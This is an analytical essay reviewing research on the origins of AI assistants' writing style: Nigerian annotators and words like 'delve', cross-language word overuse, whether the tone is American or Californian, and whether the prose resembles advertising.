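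These are Chooi's distances, with the gap between them in the last column. A larger gap means the model is closer to Nigerian English relative to American English.

| Model | Distance from US English | Distance from Nigerian English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

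The two base models have the same gap, so any difference between the tuned versions probably comes from final training. After that training, the gap grew by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, both in the direction Chooi predicted.

The changes are tiny, however. The American and Nigerian collections are 0.6617 apart, about 200 times as far as Llama 2 shifted. Chooi does not estimate how much the figures would vary if the models answered the same questions again, although their answers involved some randomness. The tuned versions of the two models are 0.6011 apart, slightly closer than the base versions, which are 0.6062 apart. That change is about as large as the whole effect that Chooi attributes to annotators, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if two different workforces had made the models less alike.

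Both tuned models ended up further from both American and Nigerian English than their base versions had been. Llama 2 moved away from American English by 0.0066 and from Nigerian English by 0.0033. The move towards Nigerian English that Chooi describes is only the difference between those two numbers.

The gap of 0.0149 in the base models is a further problem. No annotator had worked on those models, and Chooi notes that they learned from mostly American web text, yet they were already closer to the Nigerian collection. The likely reason is that the two collections contain different kinds of writing, which Chooi acknowledges as a limitation. They also differ in size, with about 400,000 word pairs in one and 7 million in the other. Most rare pairs are missing from a small collection, and the measure counts their absence as a difference. These mismatches produced a gap more than four times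 as large as the shift in Llama 2.

### Contractions

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that contributed most to the result. Pairs more typical of both Nigerian English and the tuned Llama 2 included "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". Those more typical of both American English and the tuned Llama 3.1 included "it's a", "it's not", "do you", "i was" and "and then".

The contractions are Chooi's best evidence. Most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, and formal English is a sign of education there, so a Nigerian annotator might well prefer "it is" to "it's". If final training made every model more formal, both generations should have used fewer contractions after it, but only Llama 2 did. However, one survey found that 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing. Chooi replies, rather weakly, that a survey on the subject would hardly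 exist unless contractions carried a stigma.

Genre could explain the same lists. "I was" and "and then" are common in stories and conversation, while "such as" and "by the" are common in explanatory prose from any country. If the American collection has more stories, a model that became chattier would look more American even if it had learned nothing from Americans. Meta could have made Llama 3.1 chattier by changing its guidelines or example answers, and Chooi agrees that the two models' SFT data may have differed.

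"Delve" itself doesn't fit the idea that Nigerian annotators passed on their English. The tuned Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used this supposedly Nigerian word about 49 times per million words, while the tuned Llama 2 used it about 31 times. Chooi points out that final training multiplied the word's frequency by eight in Llama 2 and only by six in Llama 3.1. But the word appeared only once in the base Llama 2's text and twice in the base Llama 3.1's, so those multiples mean very little, and Chooi draws no firm conclusion from them.

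### Who trained the two Llamas

The natural experiment depends on Nigerians having worked on Llama 2, and there is no direct evidence that they did. Chooi infers it from many AI companies' use of Scale AI and from Meta's purchase of 49% of the company in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* lists Meta among Scale's customers, but this doesn't show which countries' workers were on Meta's projects in 2023.

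Remotasks also offered many kinds of work. Gold mentions labelling lidar data, the laser measurements that self-driving cars use to detect objects. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists media labelling, copywriting and AI model training. Someone who spent 2023 labelling cars in images had no influence on Llama's use of contractions.

The closure may not have ended African workers' involvement either. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as the owner of an account on Outlier, another Scale platform, and advertised for people to do the work for a share of the pay. Six Kenyans replied, and all said they could get around the location checks. One described training language models on English-language accounts and showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before. People who trade in such accounts have reason to exaggerate, and these were Kenyans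 rather than Nigerians. But if the practice was common, some of the annotators Scale listed as Canadian were working from Kenya.

Meta's methods could also have carried earlier annotators' preferences past March 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put these models through six rounds of final training. In each round it trained the reward model on all the preference data it had so far and generated some of the new training examples with its latest models. Any judgments that Nigerians made in the early rounds could still have affected Llama 3.1, both through the reward model and through text written by models they had helped to train. If so, the true effect would be larger than Chooi's figures suggest, and Llama 3.1 would not be a clean example of a model without Nigerian annotators.

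### The same favourite words in Finnish and Chinese

The dialect explanation works best for words that are particular to one dialect. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) found that many of the words AI overuses in English have close equivalents that it also overuses in other languages. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from news sites and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with that meaning were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Nouns meaning "importance" were on the lists for 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" were on the lists for 18.

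Juzek suggests one way that English-speaking annotators might be responsible for a model's preference for the Finnish verb *korostaa* ("emphasize"), even though it is hard to see how Nigerian English could produce it. A multilingual model represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so a preference learned from English feedback can spread to the nearest words in Finnish. In that case, annotators would have passed on a general preference for emphasis, which is much harder to link to one country than "delve" is.

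The task may also have encouraged these words. A model that has to finish a news sentence has no information about what happened next, and almost any official could plausibly emphasise the importance of something. Juzek tested only tuned models, so the study can't show whether final training created the habit of using them.

The models' lists of overused words also varied by developer. In English, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. If these companies hired annotators in the same countries and dialect alone explained the overused words, the rankings should be more similar. But there is no public information on how much their workforces overlap, so this is a weak objection to the dialect explanation.

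### The missing experiment

A developer could get a much clearer answer by giving copies of one base model the same SFT and then training each copy on the preferences of annotators from a different country, as Chooi recommends. The groups of annotators would need the same guidelines, pairs of answers, deadlines and pay, and would have to be similar in age and education. Otherwise, any of the other explanations that Juzek and Ward list could account for the result.

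Adding a second set of guidelines would separate the annotators' taste from the company's. The developer would then train four models, one for each combination of country and guidelines. If contractions and compliments depended mostly on the guidelines, the people who wrote the guidelines would be responsible for the style. If Nigerian annotators produced a more formal model under both sets, that would be good evidence for Hern's idea. The researchers would have to choose the features in advance, including ones that annotators may mark down, since some reward models penalise African American English. They would also have to train at least two models on data from the same country to measure how much models differ by chance.

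A cheaper study could collect only the ratings and test whether people in Lagos, Manila and Chicago choose differently between the same two answers. It would need far more ratings than the 4,039 Juzek and Ward had in total. Even if every rating were independent, researchers would need about 6,800 usable ratings from each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between them.

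Chooi also proposes a test that doesn't need annotators. Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines, so repeating the Llama comparison should show a shift for Kenyan English and none for Philippine English. New Zealand English could serve as a further check, because few New Zealanders do this work. If Llama 2 also appeared to move towards New Zealand English, the original result would reflect formal writing more than Nigerian English.

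## Whether the tone is American or Californian

Annotators are only one way a culture could influence an assistant. Most critics who call the tone Californian are thinking of the companies, whose staff write the guidelines and choose which traits to reward. Their evidence often mixes a model's values, its cultural references and its manner of speaking. If someone asks an assistant about a quarrel with their mother, advice to put their own needs first reflects a value, a mention of Thanksgiving is a cultural reference, and "That sounds really hard" is manner. An assistant could have one without the others. It could, for example, recommend obedience to parents in the warm, therapeutic style that the critics dislike. The critics are complaining about manner, but much of the research on AI and culture is about values.

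### Values

To measure a model's values, researchers usually give it questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, work and politics. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with survey data from 65 countries. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and other Western countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of about −0.7. This is good evidence that the model's values were Western, but the study tested a finished model, so those values could have come from web text as easily as from final training.

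The values also depend on the language of the conversation. In 2025, researchers led by Jackson Lu at the MIT Sloan School of Management gave GPT the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese. The Chinese answers put more weight on relationships and context and less on the individual than the English ones. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. If final training had given GPT one Californian outlook, its values should have changed less with the language.

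A model that is fluent in a language doesn't reliably reflect its speakers' values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compared three model families with survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, the models that handled a language better also gave answers closer to those of its speakers, but there was no consistent relationship across the three families. The developer's country also seems to matter. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized autonomy, while Chinese models prioritized harmony.

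All of these studies compare countries or languages. The American average includes Texans as well as Californians, so even a perfect match to it would not be evidence that a model's tone is Californian. A model that values harmony can still begin its answer with "Great question!", so findings about a model's values don't establish its tone.

### Cultural references

The evidence on cultural references points more clearly to final training. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) put 1,320 questions to eight models in each of 24 languages. The questions covered subjects such as food, family, politics and the arts, and none named a place. A typical question was what values shape family life, and the prompt told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. Another model then identified the countries mentioned in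 each answer.

Models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. GPT-4o mini did so 78% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 65%. When they chose somewhere else, it was most often Japan or the United States:

| Model | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,601 | 1,200 |
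| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,104 | 1,006 |

These totals exaggerate Japan's lead because they leave out each country's own language. The American total excludes all questions in English, while Japan's includes 2,893 mentions from them. In the 22 languages that belong to neither country, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, and each was ahead in eleven languages. Japan's total in English is still remarkable, because all the countries where English is official, including the United States, Britain and India, had only about 3,300 mentions in English combined.

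To find out when this preference develops, the researchers compared base and tuned models, in English only. Base models already mentioned the United States often, but they spread their other answers more evenly. The researchers measured evenness with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model mentions every country equally often and 0 if it mentions only one. Final training lowered it in eleven of twelve comparisons, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the exception, a small Gemma model, it rose by 0.01. The same Llama model named 174 different countries after final training, up from 109, even though its answers were more concentrated on a few of them.

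In the Allen Institute's Olmo models, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, evenness fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after SFT and was 0.64 in the final model. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that a model's usual ways of opening and closing an answer first appear during SFT. The researchers warn that base and tuned models respond to a prompt so differently that some of the gap may have nothing to do with culture.

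This is good evidence that final training shapes an assistant's cultural habits, but the habits don't look especially Californian. *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* reports that Claude chose Kyoto and Amsterdam as dream cities along with San Francisco, and that its favourite films included *Spirited Away*. A love of Japan may be typical of well-travelled professionals in the Bay Area, but Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned Japan nearly four times as often as the United States, while GPT, made in San Francisco, mentioned the United States slightly more often than Japan. Qwen could have learned its taste from a Californian model, since developers do train models on one another's output, but then the country where a model was made would tell us little about the source of its habits.

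### American wording

Manner is harder to measure than values or references. The most thorough study of it covers spelling, vocabulary and phrasing. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American with British English in training data, models' predictions and their answers. It uses 1,813 pairs of matching words, such as "color" and "colour", and a scoring method for longer text.

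The method takes every run of two to five words in a text, discards those with names or with only very common words, and looks up how often the rest occur in American and in British books. If a phrase is four times as common in American books, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 2. The method multiplies this by a weight for how lopsided the two frequencies are, here (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so the phrase adds 1.2 points to the American side. Phrases containing one of the 1,813 pairs count for more. The final score is

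$$P_{\text{American}} = \frac{S_{\text{American}}}{S_{\text{American}} + S_{\text{British}}}$$

where each $S$ is the total number of points for that side. A text counts as American if the score is above one half. On 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, the method identified the right country 93% of the time.

Nayeem and Rafiei then asked ten models everyday questions, requesting answers first in English and then in British English. The table shows, for six of the models, what share of their answers to informal questions the method classed as American.

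| Model | Developer's country | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| Mistral Small | France | 72.3% | 38.7% |
| StableLM 2 | United Kingdom | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Falcon 3 | United Arab Emirates | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Every model defaulted to American English, including the British one, StableLM 2. It hardly changed when asked for British English, perhaps because it is very small and follows instructions less well. Its developer also reused an American tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model sees it. StableLM 2's tokenizer splits all the words in the study exactly as GPT-4's does. British vocabulary takes about 16% more tokens than American with that tokenizer, so American English had a small advantage before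 pre-training began.

The answers were about as American as the text that models learn from. The same method classed 72 to 80% of the text in six pre-training collections as American, compared with 66 to 77% for the ten models' answers to informal questions. The comparison is rough because web pages and 50-word answers are different kinds of text, but it suggests that a model could have picked up most of its American wording in pre-training, as Bjarnason supposed.

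Final training may strengthen a model's preference for American English. Across 21 public datasets for final training, 76% of the words that have a British and an American form were American, and the share was 81% in the data on preferences and safety. Nayeem and Rafiei also tested five pairs of base and tuned models on sentences that differed only in one British or American word, comparing only sentences with the same number of tokens. Every model gave the British version a lower probability, and in all five pairs the gap was wider in the tuned model.

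That consistency is impressive, but final training could produce it even if nothing in the training concerned British English. Final training tends to make a model more confident in its predictions generally, which would widen any existing gap. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of final training.

These findings show that assistants write American English by default, but not that they sound American in the sense critics mean, because the method can't measure warmth. It would score both a bank's prospectus and a wellness blog as American if they spelled "color" without a "u".

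### What happens to other Englishes

An assistant's preferred style of politeness shows more clearly when it edits someone else's writing. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026), an extended abstract for the CHI conference, had five small open models rewrite texts written in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, and counted how many of 108 expressions typical of those varieties survived. In one of its examples, the Indian office sentence "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

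When the prompt asked for a more professional and grammatical text, the models removed just over half of the expressions:

| Type of expression | Example | Rewritten as | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" | "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" | "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" | "Take necessary action" | 37.1% |

The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10%. That average seems to include texts that had no such expressions to begin with, since the researchers counted only 624 expressions in 1,490 texts.

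The change from "Respected sir" to "Hello" is close to what the critics describe, because it replaces a formal style that acknowledges rank with a casual one that treats writer and reader as equals. It also counts somewhat against the idea that Nigerian annotators pass on their English, though only 89 of the texts were Nigerian. But the prompt asked the models to make the text more professional, and many human editors in London or Toronto would have made the same changes. When the researchers asked the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions, the average loss fell by 29%. They didn't test base models, so they can't say which stage of training is responsible.

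Asking for another variety of English can also go wrong. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a Nigerian English version of an academic text, produced Nigerian Pidgin, a different language. It attributes this to a lack of Nigerian scholars' writing in the pre-training data.

Utami and Sasano (*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, 2026) tested whether AI rewriting makes other people's English more American. They trained classifiers to guess a writer's native language from a scientific abstract, with American and British English as separate categories, and then had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts. For papers from 2015 or earlier, one classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts before rewriting and 11% afterwards. Its recognition of American abstracts rose slightly, from 70% to 77%. Utami and Sasano conclude that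 rewriting makes texts from other groups look American.

Their own figures give a more complicated picture. The classifier's published precision and recall imply how often it used each label. After rewriting, it labelled about 114 of the 400 older abstracts American and about 86 Korean, although there were only 50 of each. For papers from 2023 to 2025, it labelled about 97 American and about 168 Korean. This is more likely because GPT-4o removes the small differences that the classifier had learned to use than because it writes like a Korean. The classifier would then choose whichever label best fits polished academic prose. Utami and Sasano similarly describe the trend in the use of "a" and "the" as a move towards a neutral style that the models prefer, rather than towards the style of native speakers.

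Neither of these studies can separate the effects of final training from those of earlier training, but a study of reward models can, because developers use those models only in final training. For *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues gave 17 reward models pairs of texts, one in mainstream American English and the other in African American Language, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. They produced the second text by applying rules to the first, for instance by dropping "is" from a question. All 17 models gave the mainstream version higher scores. They also scored mainstream replies higher when the user had written in African American Language, so training with them would make an assistant less likely to answer these users in their own variety.

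The result depends on how the researchers obtained the texts. Earlier testers had rated these automatic translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one reply spelled "upload" as "uploat". Some of the reward models may have given lower scores just because the text was clumsy or misspelled. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly from social media, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts had no prompts and didn't look much like chatbot answers, so they aren't an ideal test either.

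If the first result is right, the tone would be better described as the English of white, educated professionals, wherever they live, than as American or Californian. "American" would be too broad because reward models favour one American variety over another, and "Californian" would have the same problem because people speak African American Language in Oakland and Los Angeles too.

### Warmth in other languages

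If the warmth came from American English, an assistant should be warmest in English, but in July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported something closer to the opposite. The company sampled 309,815 conversations, split equally across three models and across the 20 languages people use most with Claude. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its answers expressed. The researchers then arranged values that tended to occur together along four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

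Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language, joked more, and affirmed people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge an assumption or ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

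The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but the difference could still reflect how people phrase their requests. A polite message in Hindi may get a polite answer, and Claude, which labels the conversations, may read routine Hindi stock phrases as warmth. The scale also mixes manner with values, because it counts encouragement and accuracy rather than particular phrases. Anthropic doesn't know the cause. One possibility it suggests is that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data. If so, Claude's rigor in English would be closer to what the company intended, and its warmth in Hindi would be partly an accident.

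The differences between models are better evidence about final training. Of the three, Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest, at 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, while Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet would be warmer than a random one with Opus about 58% of the time. That difference is small, but the company's location can't explain it, because the same company made both models in the same city. Anthropic thinks its decisions about character training probably contributed.

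Wired's *ChatGPT Has ‘Goblin’ Mania in the US* reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT tells users in China "I will catch you steadily" so often that the phrase has become a meme, with the chatbot shown as an inflatable airbag waiting for people to fall. Zeng Fanyu, a 20-year-old programmer in Chongqing, mocked the phrase with an April Fools' project. ChatGPT used it even when Zeng asked for code for the project, according to Index.vn's *ChatGPT's "I will catch you" line unsettles millions of Chinese users*. OpenAI seems to know about the joke, because in April it released a sample image of one of its researchers looking dismayed that the model had learned the phrase.

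One explanation reported by Wired is translation. "I've got you" is short and natural in English, but a literal Chinese version is long and strangely solemn. Chinese linguists have also noticed that ChatGPT's Chinese sentences imitate English ones, for example by using too many prepositions. If this explanation is right, a manner the model learned in English has carried over into Chinese, much as Juzek suggested for the Finnish verb meaning "emphasize".

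The phrase may also come from the language of therapy, where a promise to support someone is normal. In that case, it should appear mostly when users are upset and rarely when they ask for code, unless training spread the habit beyond its original setting, as happened with the goblins. A third possibility is that annotators or reward models gave higher scores to answers that flattered users by making them feel looked after. The phrase should then become more common during preference training than during SFT, but only OpenAI has the data to check this. The three explanations are compatible, since a therapist's phrase could be translated from English and then rewarded because people liked it.

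Max Spero, whose company makes the Pangram detector, told Wired that such repetition usually comes from final training. That would explain why ChatGPT overuses the line, but not why the line is about catching people.

The case is the best available example of a therapeutic manner that seems foreign to the people receiving it, but it is weak evidence that the manner is Californian. "I've got you" is ordinary English in many countries, and a translation from English would sound just as odd if the original had come from a British counsellor.

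### What "Californian" adds

When critics call the tone Californian rather than American, they may mean the place, the technology industry or a social class. If the tone reflects the place, an assistant should write more like a nurse from California than one from Ohio. If it reflects the industry, the assistant should write like a software company's staff, whether they work in San Francisco or Seattle.

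The evidence that the tone is specifically Californian is mostly anecdotal. Claude's favourite café in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* is weak evidence, because the story being discussed was already set in Berkeley. The author, Guive, answered the objection that Claude was matching its user by saying that this effect is real but doesn't fully explain what happened, and that it is weaker for Claude's cultural tastes than for the personal memories it invents. The prompts about tastes were as neutral as possible, such as a request for five favourite books.

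But those tastes aren't very Californian. Claude's favourite musicians included Pink Floyd, Radiohead and Björk, two English bands and an Icelander, along with the Americans Stevie Wonder and Miles Davis. Its favourite films included *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Godfather*, which are popular almost everywhere. Educated people in Melbourne or Amsterdam might well give a similar list. San Francisco is the only item clearly linked to the Bay Area, and many people who have never been to California would probably name it as a dream city too.

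When OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, some listeners disliked its vocal fry, a low creak at the end of a phrase. One game designer called the creak American and a technologist called it West Coast, which suggests that listeners use the two labels fairly loosely. A spoken voice depends on recordings and on choices about pitch and rhythm, so a West Coast accent would reveal very little about how ChatGPT writes.

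No published study seems to have compared assistants' prose with the English of different American regions or professions, so the claim that the tone is specifically Californian remains untested. The studies of grammar and spelling use national varieties, and the surveys of values use national averages. Mire and colleagues compared two varieties within the United States, but these belong to social groups rather than regions or professions.

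Researchers could test whether the tone is Californian by collecting customer-service emails, therapists' blogs and technology companies' announcements from California, several other states and, as a check, Canada and Australia. They would give base and tuned models the same ordinary questions and compare the replies with each collection, looking at grammar and at how often compliments, reassurance and offers of help appear. If the tuned models resembled customer-service emails from every region equally, the tone would be typical of customer service rather than of a region. Only a closer match with the Californian version of each kind of text would support the critics' label.

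Nayeem and Rafiei's scoring method can handle other pairs of varieties, but it needs a very large reference collection for each. They used Google Books, which separates American from British English but has no Californian section. Researchers would have to build a Californian collection, and it would have to be large because written English probably differs far less between California and Ohio than between the United States and Britain. They would also have to decide whether an email by a Texan in San Francisco counts as Californian, since many people who write for Californian companies grew up elsewhere.

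## Whether the prose resembles advertising

The comparison with advertising should be easier to test than the comparison with California, because advertising copy is a familiar style with features that a program can count. Techlimitics compared chatbots' praise to a desperate salesperson's, and Mahadevan made comparisons to police press releases and LinkedIn posts. Whether the prose resembles advertising is a separate question from whether it has a commercial motive, since an assistant could recommend a sponsor's hotel in flat prose or call a hotel a "hidden gem" when nobody had paid for the mention.

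### What to count

Advertising copy addresses the customer directly and praises things with many superlatives and intensifiers and few hedges. It also often uses contrast slogans, which replace a dull description with a grand one. The methods for counting intensifiers and hedges in this table come from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), and the method for counting contrast slogans comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026).

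| Feature | Example | How to count it | Weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | "the best", "breathtaking" | Search for listed words | Some things really are the tallest |
| Maximizers, the strongest intensifiers | "absolutely", "totally" | List of 8 words | Misses "definitely" |
| Boosters, which are milder | "very", "highly" | List of 15 words | Includes "so", "right" and "well" in all their uses |
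| Few hedges | "maybe", "probably" | Long list; a low count is closer to advertising | Includes "about" and "would" |
| Second-person address | "your dream trip" | Count "you" and "your" | Recipes also score highly |
| Contrast slogans | "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" | Search for "not X, but Y" and similar patterns | Catches ordinary contrasts |

(The word "largely" is on both the list of hedges and the list of boosters, so it counts as caution and emphasis at once.)

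None of these features belongs only to advertising. A sound test would compare assistants' everyday answers with a large collection of adverts, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Nieth and colleagues used a suitable method to measure the distance between sets of texts, but their five registers didn't include adverts. The test would also need to include customer-service emails and magazine features, because any polished, cheerful prose will probably be closer to an advert than to a BBC news report.

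Critics complain that models' prose sounds like advertising even when nobody asked for an advert. In one experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 800 participants preferred the AI's adverts to human-written ones 59.1% of the time. That shows models have learned to write in this style when asked, but not whether they use it unasked.

### "Not a course but a journey"

The contrast slogan is a form of epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which speakers correct themselves, usually with a stronger statement. Cicero used it against Catiline, who was plotting to overthrow the Roman state: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." In the modern version, the writer brings up a description that nobody thought was adequate, only to replace it.

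Boggia asked three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) for short texts in eight genres, with prompts that never mentioned rhetoric. A program then counted three patterns: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the same contrast split over two sentences. The human texts for comparison included Wikipedia articles, answers from the question site Stack Exchange, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and speeches by Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt. These are the rates per 10,000 words:

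| Genre | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Promotional text | no data | 26.4 |

Claude often used the "not X but Y" figure in promotional text, but it used the figure more in speeches and nearly as much in argument. The highest human rate is Mill's, and his writing wasn't advertising. The figure's presence in an assistant's essay is therefore weak evidence that the model is imitating advertising in particular. Boggia found no freely licensed collection of human adverts, so there is no way to tell whether Claude uses the figure more in promotional writing than a copywriter would.

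Informal answers are the genre closest to what assistants usually write, and there Claude used the figure about a sixth as often as people did. The counts are very small, though. If the passages averaged 300 words, Claude's informal answers contained about one example in total, its speeches about 17, and the human speeches eight or nine. Only the differences for speeches and informal answers reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the conventions of oratory were different.

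The program's mistakes may matter more than the size of the sample. Two people checked an Italian version of it on 206 passages, and judged 82% of the phrases it flagged in models' text to be real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text. People mostly use "not" and "but" for plain contrasts, such as "she didn't phone but she wrote". If the English program makes the same mistakes, the true rates for speeches would be about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude, which is an elevenfold difference instead of a twofold one. For informal answers, the rates would be 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, so the shortage would almost disappear. This calculation is rough, because it ignores the corrections the program missed, and Boggia didn't check the English version separately. But it suggests that readers who keep noticing the slogan could be right even where the raw counts look normal.

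Boggia also tried to reduce Claude's heavy use of the figure in Italian. Adding one line that told Claude to write affirmatively cut the rate by 72% in speeches and 70% in argument, bringing both close to the rates in a small set of human texts. In promotional text the rate fell by 48%, which could easily be due to chance.

The other attempts used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Boggia first trained it with DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic and a plain version of the same content. The model learned to rank the pairs correctly, but the rate in its own writing rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers reduced the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia had trained a small add-on to the model, and its strength can be adjusted. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, about the same as in the human comparison text. In promotional text,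 the rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength, then fell at higher settings.

These results show that final training can remove the habit, but not that final training created it. Boggia attributes the habit mainly to preference training, on the theory that annotators like answers that sound confident, and also to the amount of marketing copy on the web. Boggia tests neither cause. The study includes no base models, and the argument about annotators extends Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction.

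### Hedges and intensifiers

Measurements of confidence come from a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. The partner was either a person, who was paid for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. A second experiment used DeepSeek V3.

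The human persuaders used hedges roughly 40% more often than the models did, and the models used more maximizers. Both differences fit the comparison with advertising, but the result for boosters doesn't, at least for Claude. The researchers estimate that Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did but 0.46 fewer boosters, so it used fewer intensifiers overall. They consider their list of boosters unreliable, because words like "so" and "well" have many other uses.

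The list of eight maximizers has the opposite problem. It omits "definitely", which the researchers give as an example of the confident style. In one printed chat, Claude used the word three times while arguing, correctly, that New Zealand is southeast of Australia. The true difference in confidence may therefore be larger than reported.

The experiment is still poor evidence about ordinary answers, because the researchers had told the models to persuade. These counts also capture little of what makes prose sound like an advert. DeepSeek's messages about New Zealand, for example, contain few hedges, but they don't read like advertising because they begin with "nah" and "yup" and hardly use capital letters.

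In other settings, assistants hedge more than adverts usually do, as in InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Signs of AI writing, a guide by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, lists disclaimers about the availability of sources, which adverts don't usually include, among the most common signs of new AI text as of October 2026.

### Brochure language on Wikipedia

The same guide has the best collection of examples for the critics' side. In a section on promotional language, its editors warn that models tend towards the style of adverts or travel guides even when a user asks for an encyclopedic tone. They list words to look out for, such as "vibrant", "nestled", "renowned" and "boasts a". An article about an Ethiopian district began "Nestled within the breathtaking region of Gonder". Another, about the Algerian town of Douéra, followed the census figure of 56,998 people with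 the claim that this created "a lively community within its borders".

The best examples are on subjects with nothing to advertise. In December 2024, an edit to an article about a Hawaiian plant, *Nototrichium divaricatum*, added the claim that the species "contributes to Hawaii's rich cultural heritage". A human botanist would be unlikely to write that about a shrub. The editors also report rewrites that introduced a promotional tone but were summarized as removing one.

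The editors also wrote, in an earlier version of the guide quoted by FlowingData (2025), that models' em dashes often imitate "punched up" sales writing. Freeburg's theory that the dashes are left over from markdown would explain how common they are, but not why they so often come before a dramatic phrase.

The guide has several weaknesses as evidence of how common the style is. It doesn't compare AI text with human text on the same subjects. Wikipedia forbids promotion, so its editors look for it and notice it more than other habits. Some of the AI text may be promotional because someone wanted an advert. Fast Company (2025) explains that companies increasingly value a Wikipedia page as proof of legitimacy, and that a brand can hide its edits to that page among many AI-written edits to unrelated pages. An article on a Cadillac concept car that praises the brand's "dedication to craftsmanship"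 could have started as a press release. The plant example is harder to explain this way, and the guide notes that the tone also appears when editors aren't trying to promote anything.

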